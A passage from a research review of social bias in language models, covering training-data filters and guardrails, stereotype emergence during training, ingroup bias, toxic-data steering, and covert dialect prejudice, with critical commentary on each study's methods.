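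To test these complaints, Tripodi collected 22,174 biographies that editors had proposed for deletion between 2017 and early 2020. More than 25 percent of them were about women, compared with only 17 to 18 percent of all biographies. After discussion, editors kept about 25 percent of the women's biographies and 17 percent of the men's. Tripodi concludes that people are too quick to judge women unimportant.

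Bayer (2021), in *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility*, objects that Tripodi did not account for other differences between women's and men's biographies. For example, if women's biographies are newer on average and editors challenge new articles more often, the same numbers could arise even if editors ignored the subject's sex. Bayer adds that other researchers would also have seen bias in the opposite result, if editors had deleted more of the women's biographies. Tripodi's opening example is also weaker than it looks, because the stated reason for deleting a first Wikipedia biography of the physicist Donna Strickland in 2014, four years before she won a Nobel Prize, was copied text. The deletion statistics cannot show how much bias there is, but the interviews are still good evidence of what it is like to edit these pages.

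Newer evidence shows how much organized editing can change Wikipedia's coverage of women. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of 5,825 biology professors at American research universities. Until 2018, the women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography. By 2024, they were 25 percent more likely to have one. The shares were 9.36 percent for women and 7.47 percent for men (WIA Report, *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have a Wikipedia Biography*, 2026). Members of Women in Red had written 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015.

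Volunteers can thus close the gender gap in Wikipedia's biographies of living professors within a decade, but they can't do the same for centuries in which few sources recorded what women did. Repeating Wikipedia more often in the training mix keeps its present ratio of women to men, so a developer who wants more text about women has to look for other sources. Adding biographies of women would not remove semantic bias either. Tripodi cites a 2015 study which found that articles about women mention their subject's sex more often, with phrases like "first female mayor" or "wife of".

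### How filters work

Developers use some filters to keep harmful text out of the training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and identifies eight ways of filtering harmful text, three of which are based on the words a text contains.

The simplest filter is a word list. C4 excludes any text that contains a term from a list of mostly sexual words. This kind of filter can't distinguish pornography from sex education, or the use of a slur from an essay about it.

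A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labeled as toxic or harmless. Suppose 10 percent of the comments are toxic, but 60 percent of the comments containing the word "gay" are, because hostile commenters use it as an insult. The classifier then treats the word as a sign of toxicity. Many developers use a fast, simple type of classifier that roughly averages the learned values of the words in a text and takes little account of how they fit together. A short notice about a gay choir can therefore receive a high toxicity score even if it contains no insult. Developers still use classifiers trained on labeled comments. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, used two that were trained on comments from a public competition.

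A quality classifier compares web pages with text that the developer considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times as examples of good text, and removed web pages that differed too much from them. Ziems and colleagues say that developers' values can enter a model through such definitions of quality. Wikipedia's editors, who are mostly men, therefore influence which other pages developers use to train a model.

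Outsiders can test only the filters that developers disclose. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of harm filtering in the reports on ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

### What filters remove from ordinary web text

Dodge and colleagues (2021) showed that C4's word list removed African American English (AAE) and harmless text about sexual minorities at high rates. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) and the AboutMe study (2024) then examined filters for quality and language. In counts published by Deas and colleagues, the word list cut C4 from 395 to 365 million documents, or by about 8 percent, but cut the documents labeled as AAE by 37 percent.

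Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English. But they selected the AAE texts with the same dialect classifier, keeping those it gave a probability of 0.8 or more, and annotators had found AAE in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. The result may therefore partly reflect how the filters treat misclassified texts, such as lists of rappers, rather than how they treat the dialect.

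Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how filters affect mentions of people. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's sex and origin in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. Their "postcolonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that four of their seven filters removed.

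| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Simple toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality: similar to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters affect women most. This is true of the word list and the toxicity classifier, but the quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. Women made up 21.5 percent of the people named before filtering. At the rates in the table, the word list would lower that to about 21.2 percent, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to about 24.7 percent, a larger effect that a developer concerned only with offensive-word lists would miss.

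The method recognizes only people who have a Wikipedia page, so it misses a local nurse or shopkeeper in the news, and the audit has the same gap in coverage as Wikipedia. It also counts the people named in a text rather than those who wrote it, so a filter that keeps text about famous women may still remove much of what ordinary women write.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (June 2026) extended this work to transgender people and to guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs after release. They took 102,727 Common Crawl documents and extracted the sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin, either directly or by naming a known person. They ran four filters and three guardrails on these sentences. The table shows the percentage of mentions of transgender people,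 and of cisgender (non-transgender) people, that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: sexual-word list | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Filter: list of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Filter: simple toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Filter: HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit groups | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guardrail: Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| Guardrail: MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 |
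| Guardrail: Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 |

One of the four filters and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often, and also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The study concludes that all the filters flag marginalized groups too often, but the other three filters did not flag mentions of transgender people more often.

Stranisci and colleagues state that they calculated the rates in the table on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the table does not show that the word list removes three quarters of all web text about transgender people. The numbers do not quite fit this description, since the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77.3 percent and should reach at least 100. However the sentences were selected, the rates are far above the 2 to 4 percent that the same word list removed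 in the earlier audit.

Selecting sentences in this way can reverse a comparison. Suppose filters flag 20 of 1,000 sentences about group A, 15 of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about group B, 50 of them because of the list. The list accounts for 75 percent of the flagged sentences about A and 50 percent of those about B, yet it removes more than three times as many sentences about B. The audit gives reason to suspect that filters remove more of what people write about transgender lives, but researchers still need to measure this on unselected text.

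The rates for Central American mentions need even more caution and are too weak to support a claim about how filters treat Central Americans in general. The word list flagged 99.3 percent of these mentions and Llama-Guard 95.9 percent, while the list of slurs flagged 0.2 percent. Stranisci and colleagues report only that each region they analyzed had at least 50 sentences. A likely explanation for finding a sexual term in nearly every sentence is that many of the sentences came from a few pornographic or advertising sites. The margins of error treat each sentence as independent, so a phrase that one site repeats would make the result look more certain than it is.

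Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. The toxicity classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

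Two students cannot represent the public or the groups concerned. They gave the same answer for 85 percent of sentences, but because both kept most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance. Their agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also included extra cases on which filters and guardrails disagreed. These are probably the doubtful ones, so the share worth keeping in all flagged text may be lower. Finally, the students judged single sentences, whereas many developers remove whole documents, and a harmless sentence may come from a document that either student would have removed.

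### Balancing a corpus by variety

Grieve and colleagues propose that developers first decide which variety of a language a model should represent, then identify the dialects and registers that make it up and collect text from each. Developers need not train a new model from scratch, because they can continue pretraining an existing one on the new text.

Grieve and colleagues expect two benefits. First, models would work better for groups whose language is now scarce in the training text, which follows fairly directly from the way models learn to predict words. Second, models would stereotype less, because groups would portray themselves instead of only being portrayed by others. This second prediction is less certain, since what outsiders write about a small group can easily outweigh what the group writes about itself. Grieve and colleagues report no experiment on either prediction.

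They acknowledge one limit, which is that an accurate sample of English contains racism because some people write racist English. They propose giving extra weight to text from disadvantaged groups, or from groups whose outlook society wants to encourage. A developer who does this is choosing among a society's values rather than only sampling it, and linguistics offers no way to decide which outlook deserves the weight.

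Balancing a corpus by dialect is also difficult in practice, because a developer must know who wrote each text, and the AAE classifier shows how unreliable a guess can be. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested scored transcripts of real AAE conversations higher than lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online, so the easiest way to raise the share of AAE would be to add more lyrics and imitations. Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting more AAE without its speakers' consent could endanger their privacy. They cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, so a model may need AAE data mainly to understand the dialect.

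### From the text to the model

Even a perfect count of the documents in a corpus would not show how a model trained on it behaves. The number of documents is a poor guide to how much a model learns from them, because developers repeat some and skip others, as the Olmo 3 team did. Post-training then changes the model's behavior again. It can also be unclear whether filtering helps or harms the people whose writing it removes. C4's word list removed more than a third of the documents labeled as AAE, including ordinary writing as well as lyrics and crude imitations. A model trained without them might understand speakers of the dialect less well, caricature them less, or both. To find out, researchers have to train models on the filtered and unfiltered text and compare them.

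## Training experiments: how social patterns in text become patterns in models

Researchers can connect training text to a model's behavior by testing checkpoints, the copies that developers save while a model trains, or by changing the text and training again. Yahia and colleagues used both methods in a study published in November 2026, which tested more than 780 checkpoints. The models included ten that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text, and 25 that differed only in their training text.

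### When stereotypes appear

The main tests were StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. Both are sets of contrasting sentences, which Blodgett and colleagues had criticized in their original form. In a typical pair, one sentence says that Italy is full of lazy people and the other says that it is full of diligent people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favors the stereotyped sentence, after an adjustment for length. The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores for a version of OLMo 2 with one billion weights. The "early" column is from step 10,000 of about 1.9 million, when the model had been trained on 21 billion of its 4 trillion tokens.

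| Type of stereotype (number of pairs) | Untrained | Early | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability (65) | 52 | 74 | 72 | 71 |
| Socioeconomic status (190) | 47 | 68 | 69 | 71 |
| Physical appearance (72) | 43 | 60 | 68 | 71 |
| Gender (320) | 57 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Age (91) | 34 | 49 | 60 | 60 |
| Nationality (216) | 38 | 46 | 53 | 58 |
| Race or color (508) | 53 | 56 | 60 | 56 |
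| Religion (111) | 21 | 34 | 43 | 44 |
| Sexual orientation (93) | 28 | 41 | 48 | 41 |
| **All pairs (1,677)** | **46** | **55** | **60** | **60** |

Almost two-thirds of the overall rise came in the first 0.5% of pretraining. Post-training left the total unchanged, although the nationality score rose by 5 points and the race score fell by 4. Some of these shifts involve very few sentences. The 7-point fall for sexual orientation, for example, comes from seven sentence pairs.

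Yahia and colleagues treat a score above 50 percent as stereotyped and a score below it as the opposite, but the first column suggests that 50 percent may not be the right dividing line. An untrained model has learned nothing about religion, yet it favored the stereotyped sentence in only 21 percent of the religion pairs. Such a model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its score probably depends on how the software splits each sentence into tokens. Anyone who saw only the final score of 44 percent would think the model leans against religious stereotypes, although training had more than doubled the score.

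The ten models with different seeds were smaller, with 410 million weights. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged only from 48.8 to 52.8 percent, but their scores for physical appearance ranged from 46 to 65 percent. Two developers who use the same text and settings could therefore, by chance alone, report quite different results for one type of stereotype.

Changing the text had mixed effects. Dropping Reddit from one training mix barely changed the overall score (56.2 percent before, 56.3 after). Keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality classifier raised the score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another. The largest drop, from 59.2 to 52.0 percent, came from keeping only the 3 percent of a corpus that ranked highest on a classifier for educational text. That drop was well outside the margins of error, though the same change shifted the StereoSet score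 by only 2 points. Yahia and colleagues stress that most of the 25 models had similar profiles. But nobody designed the 25 training mixes to remove or rebalance text about social groups, so the comparison can't show how much a deliberate change would achieve.

### Looking inside the model

To see whether post-training changes how a model produces a stereotype, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The team ran each sentence three times. In the clean run, the model read it normally. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", which blurred the information about who the sentence describes. In the patched run, they kept the noise but put back the clean activations at one word and one layer. If the preference for the stereotype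 returns, the preference depends on information at that spot. They calculated how much of it returns:

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the average gap in log probability between the stereotyped sentences and their counterparts. For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2, the gap was 0.241 in the clean run and about 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the activations of the group word at the first layer raised the gap to about 0.212, which recovered 70 percent of what the noise had removed.

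These figures also show a weakness in the sentence pairs. Blurring the group word with noise removed only 40 percent of the original gap. The rest may come from traces of the word that survived the noise, or from the model giving one adjective a higher probability than the other regardless of the group. In the base models of three families (OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2), the noise removed between 40 and 85 percent of the gap, depending on the model and the type of stereotype. Some of what these tests record as stereotyping may therefore have little to do with the group.

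The team then moved activations from each base model into its post-trained version, and vice versa. Activations transplanted at the group word in the first layer worked about as well as the model's own, with the share recovered differing by at most 0.024. Post-training changed the clean gap by −9 to +14 percent. Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the representations of bias that a model forms in pretraining.

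The evidence supports that conclusion for these sentence pairs, but less so for other behavior. Post-training barely changed the weights in these models. Their median similarity to the base model's weights was 0.987 or higher, where 1 means the same direction, so interchangeable activations are unsurprising. Yet such small changes were enough to turn a text predictor into a chatbot that follows instructions, and they may also have changed how the model writes about people, as Gadhia and colleagues found in stories about workers. The patching experiment also covered only models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the largest model in the study had 13 billion.

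### "We are" and "They are"

The stereotypes in these tests concern particular groups, but social psychologists have long argued that much discrimination comes from a more general habit. According to social identity theory, people who think of themselves as members of a group (the ingroup) tend to favor it and to distrust or dislike others (the outgroup). Even a trivial division can have this effect. In classic experiments, people who learned only that they preferred the painter Klee to Kandinsky, or the reverse, treated the two groups differently.

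In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models for these biases. They had each model write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and discarded those that were very short or repetitive. A classifier then labeled each remaining sentence positive, neutral or negative. A model shows ingroup solidarity if its "We are" sentences are more often positive than its "They are" sentences, and outgroup hostility if its "They are" sentences are more often negative.

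For each comparison, Hu and colleagues calculated an odds ratio, adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Among the 56 models that could simply continue the two openings, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 2.15 times as high after "They are". At the first ratio, if 30 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45 percent of the "We are" sentences would be. Only four of the 56 models showed no solidarity, and only six showed no hostility.

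Human-written sentences from four web collections showed the same pattern, with odds ratios of 1.68 and 1.70. Most of the models did not differ significantly from this human average. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the pattern in later models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1 and Grok-3.0.

Post-trained models mostly showed weaker biases than base models, but this comparison has the same flaw as the one between Olmo 3 checkpoints, because many of the post-trained models received a different prompt. Many chat models reply to a bare "We are" with repetitive text, so Hu and colleagues gave them a random web sentence as context and asked for a new sentence with the required opening. A few models could handle both prompts, and changing only the prompt lowered both biases in one of them and raised both in another. In real conversations, where researchers don't control the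 prompt, models still showed both biases, with odds ratios of 1.80 and 1.57. Their users showed more hostility than the models did, with an odds ratio of 2.58.

The measure is crude, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples of a negative ingroup sentence is an apology to a customer for an inconvenience. Many sentences on the web that begin "We are" come from companies describing themselves, so part of the apparent solidarity may be advertising. "They are" can refer to objects such as batteries rather than to an outgroup. Ten other methods of scoring sentiment gave broadly the same results, but they can't fix this problem because they also measure tone, not whom a sentence is about.

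### Adding partisan text and taking it out again

Hu and colleagues tested whether text causes the bias by continuing to train three families of small models on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio for solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the ratio for hostility rose from 1.83 to 6.50. If 20 percent of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, a hostility ratio of 1.83 would mean that 31 percent of its "They are" sentences were negative, and a ratio of 6.50 would mean that 62 percent were. A version of GPT-2 trained on Republican posts generated text about "evil Democrats", and one trained on Democratic posts generated text describing people as "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

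They then repeated the training on edited posts. They used a word list to find sentences about "us" or "them" and a sentiment dictionary to score their tone, then removed half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all of one kind lowered the biases further, and removing all of both lowered them to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below.

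This is direct evidence of cause, because only the training text changed, but it is narrow. The team removed hostile sentences about "them" and then counted hostile sentences about "them", so the model could still have expressed the same hostility in other words. The edited model was also the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights. Removing half of these sentences had only a weak effect, which is a problem for developers because their filters miss some hostile text and, as the studies of training text found, also remove a lot of harmless text.

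The experiment also qualifies the view of Yahia and colleagues that effective remedies must act during pretraining. The models they followed kept training on a broadly similar mix of text. Hu and colleagues changed the text after pretraining had ended, and the biases shifted substantially in both directions. The two studies measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but early bias may be stable mostly because nothing in later training counteracts it.

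### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing all hostile text before pretraining can backfire, even if removing hostile sentences lowers hostility. They start from the idea that a model represents a concept, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its activations. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so some directions have to overlap.

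Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose toxicity and medical vocabulary overlap by 0.8. An engineer who pushes the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary, which makes the model worse at discussing illness. In a tiny artificial model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and became less entangled as the team added examples. Li and colleagues infer that a model trained on very little toxic text will not separate toxicity well from other concepts, making it hard to suppress toxicity without damaging the model's other abilities.

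In one experiment, researchers trained versions of OLMo with one billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Each version was trained on the same amount of C4 text, but the share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity somewhat more accurately from the activations of the model trained with the most 4chan text than from those of the model trained with none.

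The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which finds where in the model activations best separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts those activations away from toxicity as the model writes. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan. Scores rate toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts about 13 demographic groups.

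| Treatment | C4 only | 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone, but it was less toxic under every treatment. Weak steering did little harm to either model's general ability to predict text. Strong steering, which brought the 4chan model's score to 2.6, did more harm, especially to that model. When 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the C4 model.

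Li and colleagues' evidence is too limited to settle whether developers should filter toxic data, although they call their answer definitive. Their models were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the amount used for Olmo 3, and they say that developers must find the right share of toxic text by experiment. They rated toxicity with an automatic detector, and such detectors tend to misclassify text that merely mentions certain groups. They also did not measure stereotyping. The benefit depends on someone applying the treatment. If a developer publishes a base model's weights, anyone can run it untreated, and the 4chan version is then the more toxic of the two.

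The result also does not show what developers should do about text that filters remove by mistake. Adding 4chan posts to C4 is different from restoring the writing in African American English, or about gay people, that C4's word list removed. None of these studies tested whether a model trained on that missing text serves those groups better.

### Whether filtering matters for large models

Developers also filter text because they expect a cleaner corpus to produce a more capable model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this by training models with up to 7 billion weights on samples of Common Crawl. It compared a raw sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions. The mildest filter discarded about half the text, and the strictest kept 2.1 percent.

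For small models or short training, the raw text gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million weights, it gave the best results after enough passes through the sample. Larger models even gained from extra documents whose words the team had shuffled, perhaps because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear in the same document. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to handle junk without it interfering with the rest.

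Larger corpora require more computation before raw text becomes a better choice than filtered text. For a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that the raw text would become more useful for training than one standard filtered version at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs to date. This projection is a rough guide at best, because it extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. For now, they still expect filtering to help wherever computation is scarce.

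They judged models mainly by how well the models predicted three collections of text, including C4 and a set of educational pages, and did not measure bias or toxicity. Those collections are filtered or machine-written, so learning to understand a dialect from the raw web would do little to improve a model's score.

Their results weaken one defense of broad filters, which is that a capable model requires them. A developer who removes a third of the text in some dialect can't rely on that defense indefinitely, and would have to show that the removal prevents harm. But the results don't show that large models can safely be trained on any text. Mohri and colleagues expect irrelevant junk to do little harm to models, but they expect models to still learn falsehoods that look like ordinary text, such as the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France, if it is repeated often enough. Stereotypes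 are more like the false claim than the junk, because they appear in fluent sentences and change which words a model predicts after the name of a group.

### Biases that no training text contains

All the studies so far look for the same pattern in the text and in the model, but the two need not match so closely. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done, even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about what those people preferred. They warn that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling when models learn from them. Their four studies concern economic choices, so it is still unknown whether research on racism or sexism has a similar effect.

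*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the pattern altogether. It uses a game from psychology in which the player advises the mayor of a fictional city on hiring. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills one job from four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and learns at once whether the hire succeeded. The jobs fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low. The player doesn't know that every applicant has the same 90 percent chance of success in every job.

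Human players tended to repeat hires that had worked. Someone who saw a Tufa succeed as a doctor kept hiring Tufa doctors, and afterwards rated some groups as more competent or more caring than others. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly groups were sorted into jobs with a stratification index. It is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes of job, 1 if each group's hires are split evenly between two classes, and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring gives about 0.25, since 40 random hires are almost never perfectly even. People scored 0.84, while the most advanced model in each family averaged 1.39 over 30 games, with OpenAI's o3 reaching 1.83.

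Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, the question set companies use to report bias, did worse in the game. All these models are now out of date, but the trend gives no reason to expect their successors to be free of the problem.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models were already biased toward certain names. If they were, the same groups should get the same jobs in every game. For most models, job assignments varied from game to game about as much as they did among people, which suggests that chance events early in each game shaped them. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without first reasoning in writing. Its assignments were much more alike across games, so an existing bias toward a name or a position in the list may have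 contributed to its stratification, which was the highest of any model without built-in reasoning (1.79).

The researchers think the models explore too little. That explains the sorting, but exploring more wouldn't lead to more successful hires in this game. A player succeeds 90 percent of the time whether they hire only Tufa doctors or rotate among the groups. The models were told only to make successful hires, and they did. Consistent with this explanation, adding diversity to the stated goal reduced the sorting more reliably than raising the temperature or asking for written reasoning. The hires alone also don't prove that a model believes Wekis are incompetent. The applicants would suffer the same allocational harm either way, because most of them would never get a chance at the better jobs.

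The experiment shows that not every biased association in a model is copied from its training text. No web page says that Tufas make good doctors, so no filter could have prevented the association, and a developer who removed every stereotype from the training text would still have to test how a system behaves over many decisions in a row. The tendency that produced it, sticking with an early success, may come from human writing, since people show it too, or from post-training that rewards models for reaching a stated goal. Wu and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't separate these explanations. Running the same game on checkpoints from each stage of training could separate them, at least for checkpoints that have learned enough to follow the rules.

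## Attitude tests borrowed from linguistics and psychology

Direct questions no longer reveal much bias in post-trained models. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4 was given the unanswerable questions from BBQ, it correctly replied that it lacked the information 98 percent of the time. GPT-4 also rejects statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when the researchers asked it to divide two workshops between Julia and Ben, a young married couple, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management.

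Researchers call bias overt if it appears when a text names a group, and covert if it appears when the text only signals the group, for example through dialect. They have adapted two indirect attitude tests for language models, one from linguistics and one from psychology.

### Matched guise

The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched-guise technique in 1960. A bilingual person records the same passage in two languages. Listeners, who think they are hearing two people, rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence. The voice and content stay the same, so a consistent difference in the ratings reflects attitudes to the languages and their speakers. Later researchers applied the technique to dialects. Some used a different speaker for each recording, which sounds more natural but gives less control.

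*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites several such experiments on African American English (AAE). In one from 2022, people heard a Black speaker give an alibi. They judged the speaker to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than in Standardized American English (SAE), the variety that schools teach.

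Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique to models. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into SAE. One of the AAE tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. The score for an adjective is:

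score = average over all pairs of log (probability after the AAE text / probability after the SAE text)

Suppose there are only two pairs. In the first, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4 percent after the AAE text and 0.2 percent after the SAE text. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. In the second pair, both probabilities are 0.3 percent, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The score for "lazy" is the average of the two logarithms, 0.35, so the word is typically about 1.4 times as likely after AAE. A negative score would mean that the word is typically more likely after SAE. Because the score uses ratios, it does not rise just because a model gives "lazy" a high probability after any text.

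The team tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with nine wordings of the prompt. They also used a second set of tweets that were not translations of each other. This set was more realistic, because topic tends to vary with dialect in real life, but its results could partly reflect what people wrote about. Both sets gave broadly the same results.

### Comparison with surveys from 1933 to 2012

Psychologists surveyed Americans' stereotypes in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 by asking people to pick, from a list, the five adjectives that best described a group. Hofmann and colleagues used adjectives from the same list, so they could compare the models' choices with people's. For the overt test, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White".

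| Source | Five adjectives most linked with African Americans or AAE |
|---|---|
| Survey, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Survey, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, overt test | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, covert test | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

They measured how highly each model ranked the adjectives people chose in each survey, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings average 0.16. For GPT-3.5, covert agreement was 0.47 with the 1933 survey, 0.30 with 1951, 0.27 with 1969 and 0.23 with 2012. The 2012 figure was not reliably better than chance. Three older model families, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, showed the same decline. OpenAI did not give access to enough of GPT-4's probabilities for this analysis.

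Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments. But this compares a covert test of models with an overt test of people. The surveys asked people openly about a named group, and many people in 2012 knew which answers were unacceptable. Researchers also dispute how far the gradual improvement in survey answers reflects a change in belief. Americans might also look worse on a covert test today than the 2012 survey suggests, so the result doesn't prove that models are more prejudiced than people.

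### Jobs and verdicts

In a further experiment, the models completed prompts with occupations instead of adjectives. They linked AAE most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard and singer, and SAE with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Among 65 occupations with prestige ratings from an American survey, those with a stronger link to AAE had lower prestige, and the strength of the link accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in prestige. The trend was clear in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, older models that are unlikely to be used now to screen job applicants. In GPT-3.5 it was too weak to distinguish from chance, partly because that model strongly linked AAE with music and entertainment.

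The team also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet attributed to the defendant. They compared the probabilities the models gave to "convicted" and "acquitted" or, for a defendant who had committed murder, to "death" and "life". They corrected for how likely each word was without a tweet in the prompt. In a similar test, the models judged whether the speaker's IQ was high or low. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models chose the harsher answer.

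| Answer | All models, AAE | All models, SAE | GPT-4, AAE | GPT-4, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 68.7 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 35.3 |
| Death sentence | 27.7 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Low IQ | 67.0 | 60.3 | 94.5 | 83.0 |

Some models didn't fit the pattern. RoBERTa base and T5 base chose the death sentence more often for speakers of SAE, and T5 small, the smallest model in the study, chose it equally often for both dialects. Hofmann and colleagues oppose using models for legal decisions, and their results don't predict what a legal system that used AI would do, because no court would decide a case from one unrelated tweet. But a tweet about a bad dream isn't evidence of guilt in any dialect, so a fair model would have convicted both speakers equally often.

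### Prejudice against AAE or against any unusual text

A model might respond negatively to all dialects, or treat AAE as badly typed English. To test these explanations, Hofmann and colleagues calculated stereotype strength, which is the average score of the adjectives that people applied to African Americans in 1933 minus the average score of the other adjectives. On one set of stories, stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, though the figure for Indian English was not reliably above zero. Some stereotypes about Appalachians resemble those about African Americans, and the two groups' dialects share features such as "ain't", which may explain the figure for Appalachian English.

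Hofmann and colleagues then altered about a quarter of the words in the SAE tweets at random, for example by deleting a word or inserting a letter. The garbled text had a stereotype strength of 0.048, about half the 0.097 for the real AAE tweets, even though the garbled text was much harder for the models to predict. They point out that random changes sometimes produce features of AAE, such as a missing "is". An error that does not occur in AAE ("he am going") had no effect. Single features of AAE did have an effect, and the strongest was the habitual "be", as in "she be drinking".

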